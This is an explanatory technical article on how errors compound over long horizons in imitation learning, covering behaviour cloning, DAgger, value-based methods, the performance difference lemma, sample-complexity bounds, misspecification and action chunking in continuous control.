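# How a teacher's or rater's errors compound in imitation learning over long horizons

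## What is the learner copying, and where can errors enter?

In imitation learning, a program called the learner picks up a skill from a teacher that already has it. The teacher may be a person, a larger program, or a search procedure that has the right answers only during training. Engineers use imitation learning when good behaviour is easier to show or recognise than to define. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the 1988 driving system ALVINN as an early example, whose objective was to mimic human driving because good driving is hard to express as a formula. Imitation learning is now also used for robot manipulation and for distillation, which trains a small language model on the outputs of a large one.

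When a learner copies a sequence of decisions, its errors change the situations it meets later. This differs from ordinary supervised learning, where an image classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, a set of lecture notes by Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), gives a driving example in which a small steering error carries the car towards the edge. The training data come only from the centre of the lane, so the learner has no example of how to get back. Over a long task, small errors may therefore add up, multiply, or stay harmless, depending on what the learner is copying and who made the error.

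### A task with H steps

A task with horizon $H$ consists of $H$ decisions. At step $h$, the learner is in a state $s$, which describes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. The learner picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state. The probability of reaching each possible new state depends only on $s$ and $a$. This is a finite-horizon Markov decision process.

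A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each step and state, a probability $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ for every action. Its quality is the total reward it can expect over a whole run:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}$ averages over chance in the environment and in the policy's own choices. The value $V_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the same kind of total, counted from state $s$ at step $h$ to the end. $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total when the first action is $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have chosen, and $\pi$ takes over from the next step on. The two fit together:

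$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s')\big],\qquad V_h^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

with $V_{H+1}^{\pi}=0$, since nothing follows the last step. The superscript matters. A value always belongs to a particular policy, because it depends on who acts afterwards: the top of a steep slope is a good place for an expert skier and a bad one for a beginner standing on the same spot.

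The advantage $A_h^{\pi}(s,a)=Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)-V_h^{\pi}(s)$ measures how much better action $a$ is in state $s$ than $\pi$'s choice is on average. Its average over $\pi$'s own choices in that state is zero by definition.

Last, $d_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that a run of $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$. It depends on all the actions $\pi$ took in the first $h-1$ steps, so two policies that rarely disagree can still visit quite different states.

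Two conventions cause confusion in this literature. The first is that many papers, including Ross and Bagnell's *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), use costs instead of rewards and call the expected future cost the cost-to-go. Their formulas carry over to rewards with the sign flipped. The second is the scale of the rewards, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) treats separately from the horizon. This separation matters because the total reward can reach $H$ if every step can give a reward of 1, but a task with one pass-or-fail mark at the end never gives more than 1, however long it is. For such a task, a bound that allows a loss of 5 is uninformative.

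Text generation has the same structure. In Sun and van der Schaar's account, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the new state is the old text with that token appended. The horizon is the maximum number of new tokens. The set-up has no reward, so developers have to estimate one from data.

### Actions to copy, or judgements to follow

A teacher can supply two quite different things. The first is actions. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, the learner receives a set $\mathcal{D}$ of states from the teacher's own runs, each with the action the teacher took there, and training picks the policy that makes those actions most probable:

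$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

In interactive imitation, the learner acts and the teacher labels the states the learner reaches. Each label gives the action the teacher would take, but not how bad the alternatives are. Ross and Bagnell give an example in which someone is learning to drive near a cliff and the training objective counts disagreements with the expert driver. If the car goes over the edge at once, the expert's advice from then on is just to go straight, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that minimises disagreements may therefore learn to drive off the cliff immediately.

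The second thing a teacher can supply is a judgement of how well each action will turn out, $Q_h^{\pi'}(s,a)$, where $\pi'$ is the teacher's policy. Even a crude estimate, such as a very high cost for driving off a cliff, would fix the problem in the example. Ross and Bagnell's algorithm AggreVaTe measures this value. The learner runs the task up to a random step and tries an action, then the teacher takes over until the end, and the algorithm records the cost the teacher incurs. This is slow because each measurement may take an entire run, whereas a demonstrator can label every state along the way. Asking a rater to predict how the action will turn out takes less effort, but the rater may be wrong.

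Judgements also leave out things that do not matter. If a teacher chooses on a whim between two equally good routes, a learner has to reproduce the whim to copy the teacher, but it can do as well as the teacher just by knowing that the routes have the same value. Viano and colleagues base their case for value-based imitation on this kind of redundancy. They also prove that the redundancy is not enough without interaction, because a learner that can represent only the teacher's values needs the teacher's answers on the states it reaches itself.

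### Where the loss comes from

A learner can end up worse than the best possible policy because of its own errors, errors in the teacher's actions, or errors in the teacher's judgement. These call for largely different remedies.

A fitting error is the learner's failure to reproduce what the feedback recommends. It can occur because there is too little data or because the learner is too small, in which case more data does not help. Viano and colleagues tested the second case on simulated control tasks, using a teacher network 64 units wide and progressively narrower learner networks. Their interactive value-based method performed better than behaviour cloning and interactive copying of actions, and the gap was widest for the smallest learners. The size of a fitting error therefore depends on what the learner has to fit, as well as on its size and the amount of data.

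Fitting errors can be harmful even when all the feedback is correct. Ross and Bagnell describe a short, narrow road between cliffs and a long, safe road to the same goal. The expert takes the narrow road and arrives sooner, but no policy available to the learner can stay on it. The expert's cost-to-go is correct for the expert and is lower on the narrow road, so the learner goes that way and eventually falls off, whereas it might have done better with a worse teacher.

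The next source of loss is a teacher who is right about its own prospects and acts suboptimally. Here $Q^{\pi'}$ is accurate but $\pi'$ is not the best policy. This is more common than the word "expert" suggests: *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) allows the expert to be any policy at all, the learner's own starting policy included. A learner that copies actions perfectly inherits the teacher's whole shortfall. A learner that follows truthful values need not, since in a given state they may rank some other action above the teacher's habitual one. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, saw this in simulation, where learners trained on a teacher's cost-to-go beat that teacher by 25% at balancing a pole on a cart and by 5.8% at swinging up a jointed arm. On a hopping robot they reached 97% of the teacher's score. (Sun and colleagues report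 the best policy found so far in training, which flatters the learner somewhat.)

That leaves the teacher or rater who misjudges values. Write the reported value as

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=Q_h^{\pi'}(s,a)+\varepsilon_h(s,a).$$

Sun and colleagues assume that the teacher's values are either known or can be estimated without bias, for instance by repeated trial runs. This isn't guaranteed with a human rater. Part of the rater's error $\varepsilon$ varies from one rating to the next and averages out, but part recurs whenever the same kind of case comes up, and more ratings don't reduce it. Misjudgement is a separate source of loss only when the learner trains on the judgements. If the learner copies actions instead, a demonstrator's false beliefs about which actions work best matter only because they make the demonstrator act worse, as any suboptimal teacher would.

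### The performance difference lemma

One identity underlies nearly every bound in this field. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi')=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi}}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A_h^{\pi'}(s,a)\big].$$

The difference in performance between $\pi$ and $\pi'$ is the sum, over the states $\pi$ visits, of how much better or worse $\pi$'s action is than what $\pi'$ would do there, assuming $\pi'$ acts from then on. The usual reference is Kakade and Langford (2002), *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, though Viano and colleagues trace the result back to Howard in 1960. Kakade and Langford worked with endless tasks in which each further step of delay shrinks a reward by a factor $\gamma<1$, and there $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$. The finite version is easy enough that Sun (2021) leaves it as an exercise in *Note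 on Performance Difference Lemma*. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) applies the lemma to language models that write code over several turns.

The shortest proof is the one Ross and Bagnell give, here with rewards in place of costs. Let $\rho_h$ be the policy that follows $\pi$ for the first $h$ steps and $\pi'$ for the rest. Then $\rho_H=\pi$ and $\rho_0=\pi'$, and the difference telescopes:

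$$J(\pi)-J(\pi')=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[J(\rho_h)-J(\rho_{h-1})\big].$$

Both $\rho_h$ and $\rho_{h-1}$ follow $\pi$ through step $h-1$, so they collect the same expected reward up to that point and reach step $h$ with the same state distribution, $d_h^{\pi}$. At step $h$, $\rho_h$ follows $\pi$ while $\rho_{h-1}$ follows $\pi'$. From step $h+1$ on, both follow $\pi'$. The expected reward from a state $s$ at step $h$ onward is therefore $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}[Q_h^{\pi'}(s,a)]$ under $\rho_h$ and $V_h^{\pi'}(s)$ under $\rho_{h-1}$. The difference is the expected advantage of $\pi$'s action, and averaging it over $d_h^{\pi}$ and summing over $h$ gives the lemma.

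The proof doesn't assume that either policy is good or that the two are similar. The result is an exact equality that splits the difference between the policies over the whole run into $H$ one-step judgements. This is why training on one-step feedback makes sense in a long task. If the teacher's one-step judgements are right and the learner acts on them, the learner will also do well over the whole run.

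There is a catch, and it sits in the subscript $d_h^{\pi}$. The judgements have to hold on the states the *learner* visits. Exchange the names of the two policies and the lemma gives the same difference on the teacher's states:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi')=-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi'}}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'_h(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A_h^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The performance gap between teacher and learner can be calculated from the teacher's advantages on the learner's states or from the learner's advantages on the teacher's states. Demonstrations provide the teacher's states, but not the learner's advantages, which the teacher cannot report and which change as the learner trains. Demonstrations alone are therefore not enough for either calculation, and behaviour cloning's loss can grow as the square of the horizon. Kakade and Langford point to a related "measure mismatch": a policy can look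 nearly unimprovable on the states it visits and still be far from optimal, because an optimal policy would spend its time in other states.

The lemma also makes the three sources of loss exact. Let $\pi^{\star}$ be an optimal policy and let $g_h(s)$ be the action with the highest *reported* value $\hat Q_h(s,a)$. Write $Q'$, $V'$ and $A'$ for the teacher's true values and advantages, and $Q'_h(s,\pi)$ for the average of $Q'_h(s,a)$ over the learner's choices. Apply the lemma to the learner and the teacher, then add and subtract $\max_a Q'_h(s,a)$ and $Q'_h(s,g_h(s))$ inside the sum:

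$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi^{\star})-J(\pi)=\;&\big[J(\pi^{\star})-J(\pi')\big]-\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi}}\big[\max_a A'_h(s,a)\big]\\
&+\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi}}\big[\max_a Q'_h(s,a)-Q'_h(s,g_h(s))\big]\\
&+\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi}}\big[Q'_h(s,g_h(s))-Q'_h(s,\pi)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the teacher's suboptimality, minus whatever a learner could recover by taking the best action under the teacher's true values. The second is the loss from misjudged values. It is never negative, and it is zero wherever the action the rater scores highest is the best one, even if all the rater's scores were wrong. The third is the fitting error, which can have either sign because a learner that fails to follow bad advice may do better as a result. All three sums run over the learner's states, so a wrong rating adds no loss in a state the learner never reaches,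 but can add loss on every run if the learner always reaches that state.

### Twenty steps, careful or hasty

A small task illustrates these quantities. It has $H=20$ steps, and each step offers a careful action and a hasty one. The only reward is given at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A run with $k$ hasty choices succeeds with probability $1-0.02k$, and hasty choices have no benefit that the reward includes. The state consists of the step number and the number of hasty choices so far.

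After each action, a rater estimates the probability that the run will succeed if all remaining choices are careful. If the run had $k$ hasty choices before the action, the true probability is $1-0.02k$ after a careful action and $1-0.02(k+1)$ after a hasty one. The action gap, the difference in true value between the best action and the next best, is therefore 0.02 at every step, regardless of earlier choices. After three hasty choices, for example, the rater has to distinguish a 94% chance of success from a 92% chance.

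## How fast do copying errors grow when the teacher is right?

A faultless teacher in the twenty-step task always takes the careful action, so its runs only pass through states with no earlier hasty choices. Suppose a learner copies this teacher and picks the hasty action 1% of the time in those states. Its first slip leads to a state that never appears in the training data, so the data do not determine what it does next. If it returns to careful actions and still slips 1% of the time, it makes 0.2 hasty choices per run on average, and its chance of success falls by 0.004. If it is hasty at every step after the first slip, it makes almost 2 hasty choices per run on average, and its chance of success falls by about 0.04, ten times as much, even though its error rate on the teacher's states is the same.

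### The quadratic bound

Take a deterministic teacher, one that always chooses the same action in the same state at the same step, and a deterministic learner. Let $\eta_h$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the teacher's at step $h$, in the states the teacher visits, and let $\eta$ be the average of $\eta_h$ over the $H$ steps. (Most papers write $\epsilon$ for this rate, but $\varepsilon$ already stands for a rater's error about values.) The performance difference lemma, in the version that runs over the teacher's states, gives

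$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi'}}\big[Q_h^{\pi}(s,\pi'_h(s))-V_h^{\pi}(s)\big].$$

Where learner and teacher agree, the bracket is zero. Where they differ, it is at most $H-h+1$, because only that many rewards are left to lose and each is at most 1. Hence

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\le\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h+1)\,\eta_h\le \eta H^2.$$

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives this bound. One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps where the learner can make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that one mistake can spoil.

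To see how close a real learner can come to the bound, suppose it makes an error with probability $\eta$ at each step and receives no reward from its first error onward. The first error occurs at step $t$ with probability $\eta(1-\eta)^{t-1}$, and the learner then loses $H-t+1$ rewards. The table shows the expected loss for $\eta=0.01$ and compares it with that of a learner that loses only one reward per error, with no further effect.

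| Steps $H$ | Each slip costs 1 | Lost after the first slip | Bound, $\min(H,\eta H^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.97 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 1,000 |

When the task grows from 10 steps to 100, the loss grows seventyfold for the learner that never recovers. After that the growth slows, because the loss can't exceed $H$. The loss grows quadratically only in tasks that are short compared with $1/\eta$, the typical number of steps before the first mistake, and in longer tasks the learner fails.

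The quadratic rate doesn't require permanent failure. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one output at a time. In training it always receives the correct previous output, and in use it receives its own. The expected number of mistakes over $H$ outputs is

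$$\frac{H}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\eta)^{H+1}}{4\eta}+\frac12,$$

which fits a chain where one slip makes all later outputs wrong until another slip puts them right again. With $\eta=0.01$ this comes to 1.9 mistakes in 20 outputs and 28.7 in 100. In a very long sequence about half the outputs are wrong, although the program is 99% accurate on its training task.

### DAgger

If the training data lack the states the learner reaches, an obvious remedy is to collect data in those states. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to do this.

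1. The teacher performs the task. The program records each state together with the teacher's action and trains a first policy on these pairs.
2. The current policy performs the task. For every state it reaches, the teacher names the action it would have taken there.
3. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
4. After $N$ rounds of steps 2 and 3, the program keeps the policy that does best on validation runs.

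In early rounds the teacher may also control some of the steps, because the first policies make crude mistakes and would otherwise fill the data set with states that later policies never visit.

The guarantee comes from online learning, the study of programs that choose repeatedly and learn the loss of each choice afterwards. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the rate at which a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the teacher on the states that the $i$-th policy $\pi_i$ visited. (In practice training uses a smoother loss that is never smaller than this rate.) A no-regret algorithm satisfies

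$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)+\gamma_N,\qquad \gamma_N\to0.$$

The left side averages each policy's error rate on the states it reached itself. This average is at most that of the best single policy in hindsight, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the rounds increase, so at least one policy in the sequence has an error rate that low on its own states. Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point), and then the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $H$. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so the theorem is only a guide for such networks.

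A low error rate on the learner's own states helps only if each error is cheap. Define the recoverability constant as the most that one wrong action can cost when the teacher takes over right after it:

$$\mu=\max_{h,s,a}\big[Q_h^{\pi'}(s,\pi'_h(s))-Q_h^{\pi'}(s,a)\big].$$

Write $\tilde\eta$ for the learner's error rate on its own states. The performance difference lemma, now over the learner's states, gives

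$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi}}\big[Q_h^{\pi'}(s,\pi'_h(s))-Q_h^{\pi'}(s,\pi_h(s))\big]\le\mu H\tilde\eta.$$

In the twenty-step task, $\mu$ equals the action gap, 0.02. For a driver who drifts out of the lane, $\mu$ is the few seconds a good driver needs to steer back. For a driver next to a cliff, $\mu$ can be the whole remaining reward. In that case $\mu$ is of order $H$ and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger therefore turns quadratic growth into linear growth only in tasks where the teacher could recover from the learner's mistake.

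The rates $\eta$ and $\tilde\eta$ also differ. With DAgger, the learner must fit both the teacher's ordinary driving and its recoveries, which may be harder, so a learner of limited size can end up with a higher error rate than it would have with behaviour cloning on easier data. Comparing $\eta H^2$ with $\mu H\tilde\eta$ as if the two rates were equal therefore favours DAgger.

Still, DAgger's advantage over behaviour cloning was large in the original experiments. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear controller learned from a human player to steer a kart around a track floating in space, using a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps of data, because the human's laps were all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the controller never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the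 teacher was a near-optimal planning program with access to the game's internal state. The behaviour-cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped from some distance away and never showed how to jump from right beside one. DAgger's Mario got stuck this way in its own runs and learned to get out.

On a third task, reading handwritten words letter by letter, the gain was much smaller, from 83.6% to 85.5% of characters correct. The learner's earlier guesses were only a small part of its input, so a wrong guess changed the input for the next letter only slightly.

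### How many demonstrations does it take?

Both bounds take an error rate as given and leave open how much data a learner needs to reach it. Ross and Bagnell's 2010 worst case assumes such a rate, but Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that behaviour cloning solves that task perfectly after one demonstration. They asked how the loss depends on the number $N$ of demonstrations, for a task with a finite set $\mathcal{S}$ of states and a learner that stores a separate action for every state and step.

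In behaviour cloning, the learner copies the teacher exactly wherever it has an example, so it can err only in states missing from the data. A state that the teacher reaches at a given step with probability $p$ is missing from all $N$ runs at that step with probability $(1-p)^N$. It therefore adds at most $p(1-p)^N$ to the expected error rate, which never exceeds $1/(eN)$, where $e\approx2.72$. Summing over the states gives an expected error rate of at most $|\mathcal{S}|/(eN)$, so by the quadratic bound the expected loss is at most $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/(eN)$. With 50 states, 20 steps and 1,000 demonstrations, this bound is 7.4 out of a possible 20. A task twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee.

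Rajaraman and colleagues then proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For every learner there is a task on which it loses at least on the order of $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$, even if it acts in the environment for $N$ runs and asks the teacher about every state it reaches. After $N$ runs the learner still hasn't visited some states, so it doesn't know what the teacher would do there or where each action leads. The proof constructs a task in which a wrong guess in such a state ruins the rest of the run.

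The lower bound is consistent with the linear growth that made DAgger attractive, because it applies to the worst task, where mistakes can't be repaired. When $\mu$ is of order $H$, DAgger's bound is quadratic too. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses a version of DAgger whose loss in this setting is at most of order $\mu|\mathcal{S}|H/N$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If one mistake adds at most 1 to the loss, asking the teacher questions does save a factor of $H$.

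Knowing how the environment works can help the learner even when asking the teacher questions cannot. When the learner knows exactly where each action leads, as it would with a perfect simulator, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm with a loss of order $|\mathcal{S}|H^{3/2}/N$, without any assumption about recoverability. The algorithm copies the teacher in states it has examples for, and in other states it chooses actions that make its runs resemble the teacher's overall.

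### Behaviour cloning without a horizon penalty

For more than a decade the usual lesson from these results was that behaviour cloning suffers from long tasks and interactive imitation does not. Foster and colleagues showed that much of the penalty came from the way earlier work measured and analysed errors. Their subject is behaviour cloning with the log loss, $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is also the standard loss for training a language model on text. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner can represent, and let $n$ be the number of demonstrated runs. The conditions are:

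- The teacher is deterministic.
- $\Pi$ contains the teacher's policy, a property known as realizability.
- The total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$, and $R$ does not grow with $H$.
- The size of the policy class, measured by $\log|\Pi|$, does not grow with $H$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

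$H$ does not appear. With a million candidate policies, $\delta=0.05$, a pass-or-fail reward and 1,000 demonstrations, the loss is at most 0.14, whether the task has twenty steps or twenty thousand. (The bound counts whole runs, and a longer run does contain more recorded actions.)

The proof replaces the error rate per step with the probability that learner and teacher disagree *anywhere* in a run. Both follow the same path until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting. The shift from the teacher's states to the learner's, which added a factor of $H$ in the older argument, therefore adds none here. The learner loses nothing in a run without a disagreement and at most $R$ in a run with one, so its expected loss is at most $R$ times this probability.

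The probability is small because training with the log loss estimates the distribution of the teacher's entire runs. The error of this estimate shrinks as $\log|\Pi|/n$ however long the runs are, by a standard result on maximum likelihood. The older analysis used the same rate for the average error per step, then multiplied it by the run length $H$.

These conditions can fail. If every step can give a reward of 1, then $R=H$ and the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to $H$. If the policy has separate parameters for every step, $\log|\Pi|$ is also proportional to $H$. When both are true, the quadratic growth returns, as in the setting Rajaraman and colleagues study. Neural networks normally use the same weights at every step, so the case where $\log|\Pi|$ does not grow with $H$ is more relevant to them.

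A teacher who chooses at random is harder to copy even if all its choices are good. The loss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, and with a reward at every step a learner may again need on the order of $H^2$ demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that interacting with the teacher cannot remove this worst case either. The number needed drops to order $H$ if no single action changes the teacher's expected future reward by more than a constant.

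Their experiments used learners with the same network architecture as the teacher, so that the learner could in principle match it. They varied the task length from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated two-legged walker and from 50 to 300 for the Atari game Beamrider, scaling the rewards to keep the teacher's total fixed. The loss did not grow with task length, and in Beamrider it fell slightly, perhaps because longer runs contain more recorded actions.

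In a language task, however, loss did grow with length. A small transformer learned from another transformer to close a string of open brackets in the right order, and with the same number of demonstrations, its loss rose as the strings became longer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because longer bracket strings require a more complex policy and so break the fourth condition. Foster and colleagues supported this explanation with a rough measure of complexity based on the size of the teacher's weights, which also grew with length. But the example shows that the theorem is limited in practice, because in many tasks of interest, including most writing and programming, the longer version is also harder.

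### What questions to the teacher still buy

When the policy shares its parameters across steps and every step carries a reward, the error bound for behaviour cloning grows only linearly with $H$. Linear growth used to be DAgger's advantage. Foster and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound of order $H/n$ for every algorithm, including interactive ones, on a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and $\mu=1$. So no interactive method can improve on behaviour cloning for all policy classes at once, even when mistakes are easy to repair.

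That comparison charges the same for a demonstrated run and for a run of the learner's in which the teacher labels every state. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. Their algorithm, Stagger, lets the current policy perform the task, picks one state at random from the run, asks the teacher about that state alone, and updates the policy at once. After $N$ such questions, with $B$ candidate policies, the loss is at most

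$$\mu H\cdot\frac{\log B+2\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

Suppose one answer costs $C$ times as much as one recorded step of a demonstration. For the price of $N$ answers, behaviour cloning gets $CN/H$ full demonstrations, which guarantees a loss of order $RH\log B/(CN)$. Interaction has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$, so whether it is worth the price depends on the recoverability $\mu$. In the twenty-step task, $R=1$ and $\mu=0.02$, so ignoring constants, interaction has the better guarantee until an answer costs about fifty times as much as a recorded step.

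On four simulated robots with runs of 1,000 steps, Stagger matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though the gains were small on the easier robots. Li and Zhang also tested a mixture that starts with demonstrations and then queries the teacher. They prove that its guarantee is not much worse than that of either source of data alone. The mixture did better than both in some environments and at some label prices.

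Interaction can also let the learner skip things that are hard to learn and don't matter. In one construction by Foster and colleagues, the task has only two steps. The teacher's first action follows a very complicated random rule, but its second action is simple and can make up for anything that happened in the first. A learner that only sees demonstrations has to reproduce the complicated rule, because it never sees what the teacher would do after a different first action. DAgger can get the first step wrong, query the teacher about the second, and match the teacher's performance after a handful of runs. This benefit doesn't depend on the length of the task. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but many people who can't reproduce an expert's opening can still learn how to continue from a slightly worse position.

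### When the learner cannot match the teacher

Of the four conditions for horizon-free behaviour cloning, realizability may fail most often in practice. A learner that cannot represent the teacher's policy is *misspecified*. If its lowest achievable error rate per step is $\eta_0$, the guarantee for behaviour cloning that minimises the number of wrong actions contains a term of order $RH\eta_0$, which Foster and colleagues note is tight in general. They remove the factor $H$ by assuming that the best available policy produces a distribution over entire runs close to the teacher's. This is a much stronger assumption than a low error rate per step, because small mismatches at every step usually add up to a large one over a long run.

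In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in simulated walking robots. The teacher had access to the simulator's exact state. The learner had only the last three camera images, from which it could not always recover the state, so it could not imitate the teacher perfectly. They varied the task length from 50 to 450 steps, scaled the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, and divided the loss by the learner's average error in predicting the teacher's actions. This ratio rose strongly with the horizon for behaviour cloning and more weakly for DAgger. It had hardly grown in similar tasks with well-specified learners, which can in principle imitate the teacher perfectly. Song and colleagues suggest that misspecification "may be the more fundamental source" of horizon dependence than the error from having too few demonstrations.

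The evidence is indirect, because it compares one group's robots with another's, and the experiment didn't vary misspecification while holding everything else fixed. But a theoretical result in the same paper makes the mechanism plausible. Suppose that at each step the learner's observation is corrupted with probability $\delta$. If the state changes at random from step to step, earlier images contain no information about the present one, and the learner cannot avoid errors at a rate of about $\delta$. In the worst case, the distribution of its runs then differs from the teacher's by an amount of order $\min(1,\delta H)$, no matter how many past images it stores. If the state instead changes deterministically, successive images soon reveal it, and a learner that makes full use of its history has a total loss of only order $\delta$. Whether misspecification compounds therefore depends on whether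 the learner can find out later what it missed.

When the learner cannot copy the teacher exactly, this also causes problems for algorithms that start the learner's practice runs from states on the teacher's path. Earlier guarantees for these algorithms assumed that the learner could stay on that path. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) replaces this assumption with a structural condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. Under this condition, efficient algorithms can still avoid quadratic error growth.

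### Continuous actions

So far, each action has counted as either right or wrong. But a command to a robot's motor is a real number, and a learned command will almost never equal the teacher's exactly. Counted this way, the error rate would be 100% from the start and every bound would be useless. For continuous actions, the important questions are how far the learner's path drifts from the teacher's and whether that drift shrinks or grows by itself.

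A one-line model shows how much depends on this. Let the learner's command be off by 0.001 at every step, and let the existing deviation $e_t$ be multiplied by a factor $\rho$ from one step to the next:

$$e_{t+1}=\rho\,e_t+0.001,\qquad e_0=0.$$

With $\rho=0.9$, the deviation levels off at 0.01. With $\rho=1.1$, it grows exponentially, which is much faster than quadratically, and reaches 0.06 after 20 steps and about 138 after 100.

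Control engineers call a system exponentially stable if the effect of a disturbance dies away geometrically, as it does with $\rho=0.9$. The system may be stable *open-loop*, when commands follow a fixed plan regardless of the current state, or *closed-loop*, when a controller, here the teacher, reacts to the state at every step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some families of tasks with both kinds of stability and a smooth, deterministic teacher, the learner's error in use exceeds the best achievable error on the teacher's data by a factor that grows exponentially with $H$. The result holds for any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy that reacts to the current state, with or without random noise of a fixed kind.

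The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own teacher. Each teacher's reactions stabilise its own environment and destabilise the other, and there are too few demonstrations to tell which environment is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it is a poor imitation of either teacher. Any compromise the learner settles on will destabilise one of the two environments, where its small errors multiply. In a simulation of such a system, sending random commands or none at all led to larger deviations at first but over time did better than every learned policy, because the learner's own reactions caused the instability.

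This doesn't contradict the horizon-free theorem, which requires the learner's whole run to match the teacher's exactly with high probability. Such a match is possible when there is a finite list of actions, but practically impossible when actions are real numbers.

The lower bound applies to smooth policies that react at every step, so it doesn't cover *action chunking*, a common practice in robotics. In action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of commands and the robot carries them all out before the policy observes the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential error growth if the system is stable open-loop. While a chunk runs, the commands don't respond to the learner's own deviation, so the deviation has time to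 die away before the next reaction. Many robot systems meet the stability condition because the policy outputs only a desired hand position and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there. The policy then commands the robot and controller together, and the controller makes that combined system stable.

Researchers disagree about why chunking works on real robots. Other proposed explanations are that it helps the policy cope with information missing from the robot's observations, that it lets the policy commit to one of several strategies in the data, or that predicting several steps ahead produces better internal representations. Zhang and colleagues found a benefit in simulated tasks where the learner observes the full state and the teacher has a single strategy, so missing information and competing strategies can't fully explain why chunking helps. Both may still contribute in messier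 data.

If the system is unstable without a controller, chunking doesn't help, because deviations grow while the policy carries out each chunk without new observations. Simchowitz and colleagues show that in this case no method that learns only from the teacher's ordinary runs can avoid exponential error growth. They also prove that behaviour cloning does well if the teacher's runs are spread widely enough around the usual path. A simple way to get such data, given by Zhang and colleagues, is to add random noise to the teacher's commands during some demonstrations. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the recording includes the teacher's corrections.

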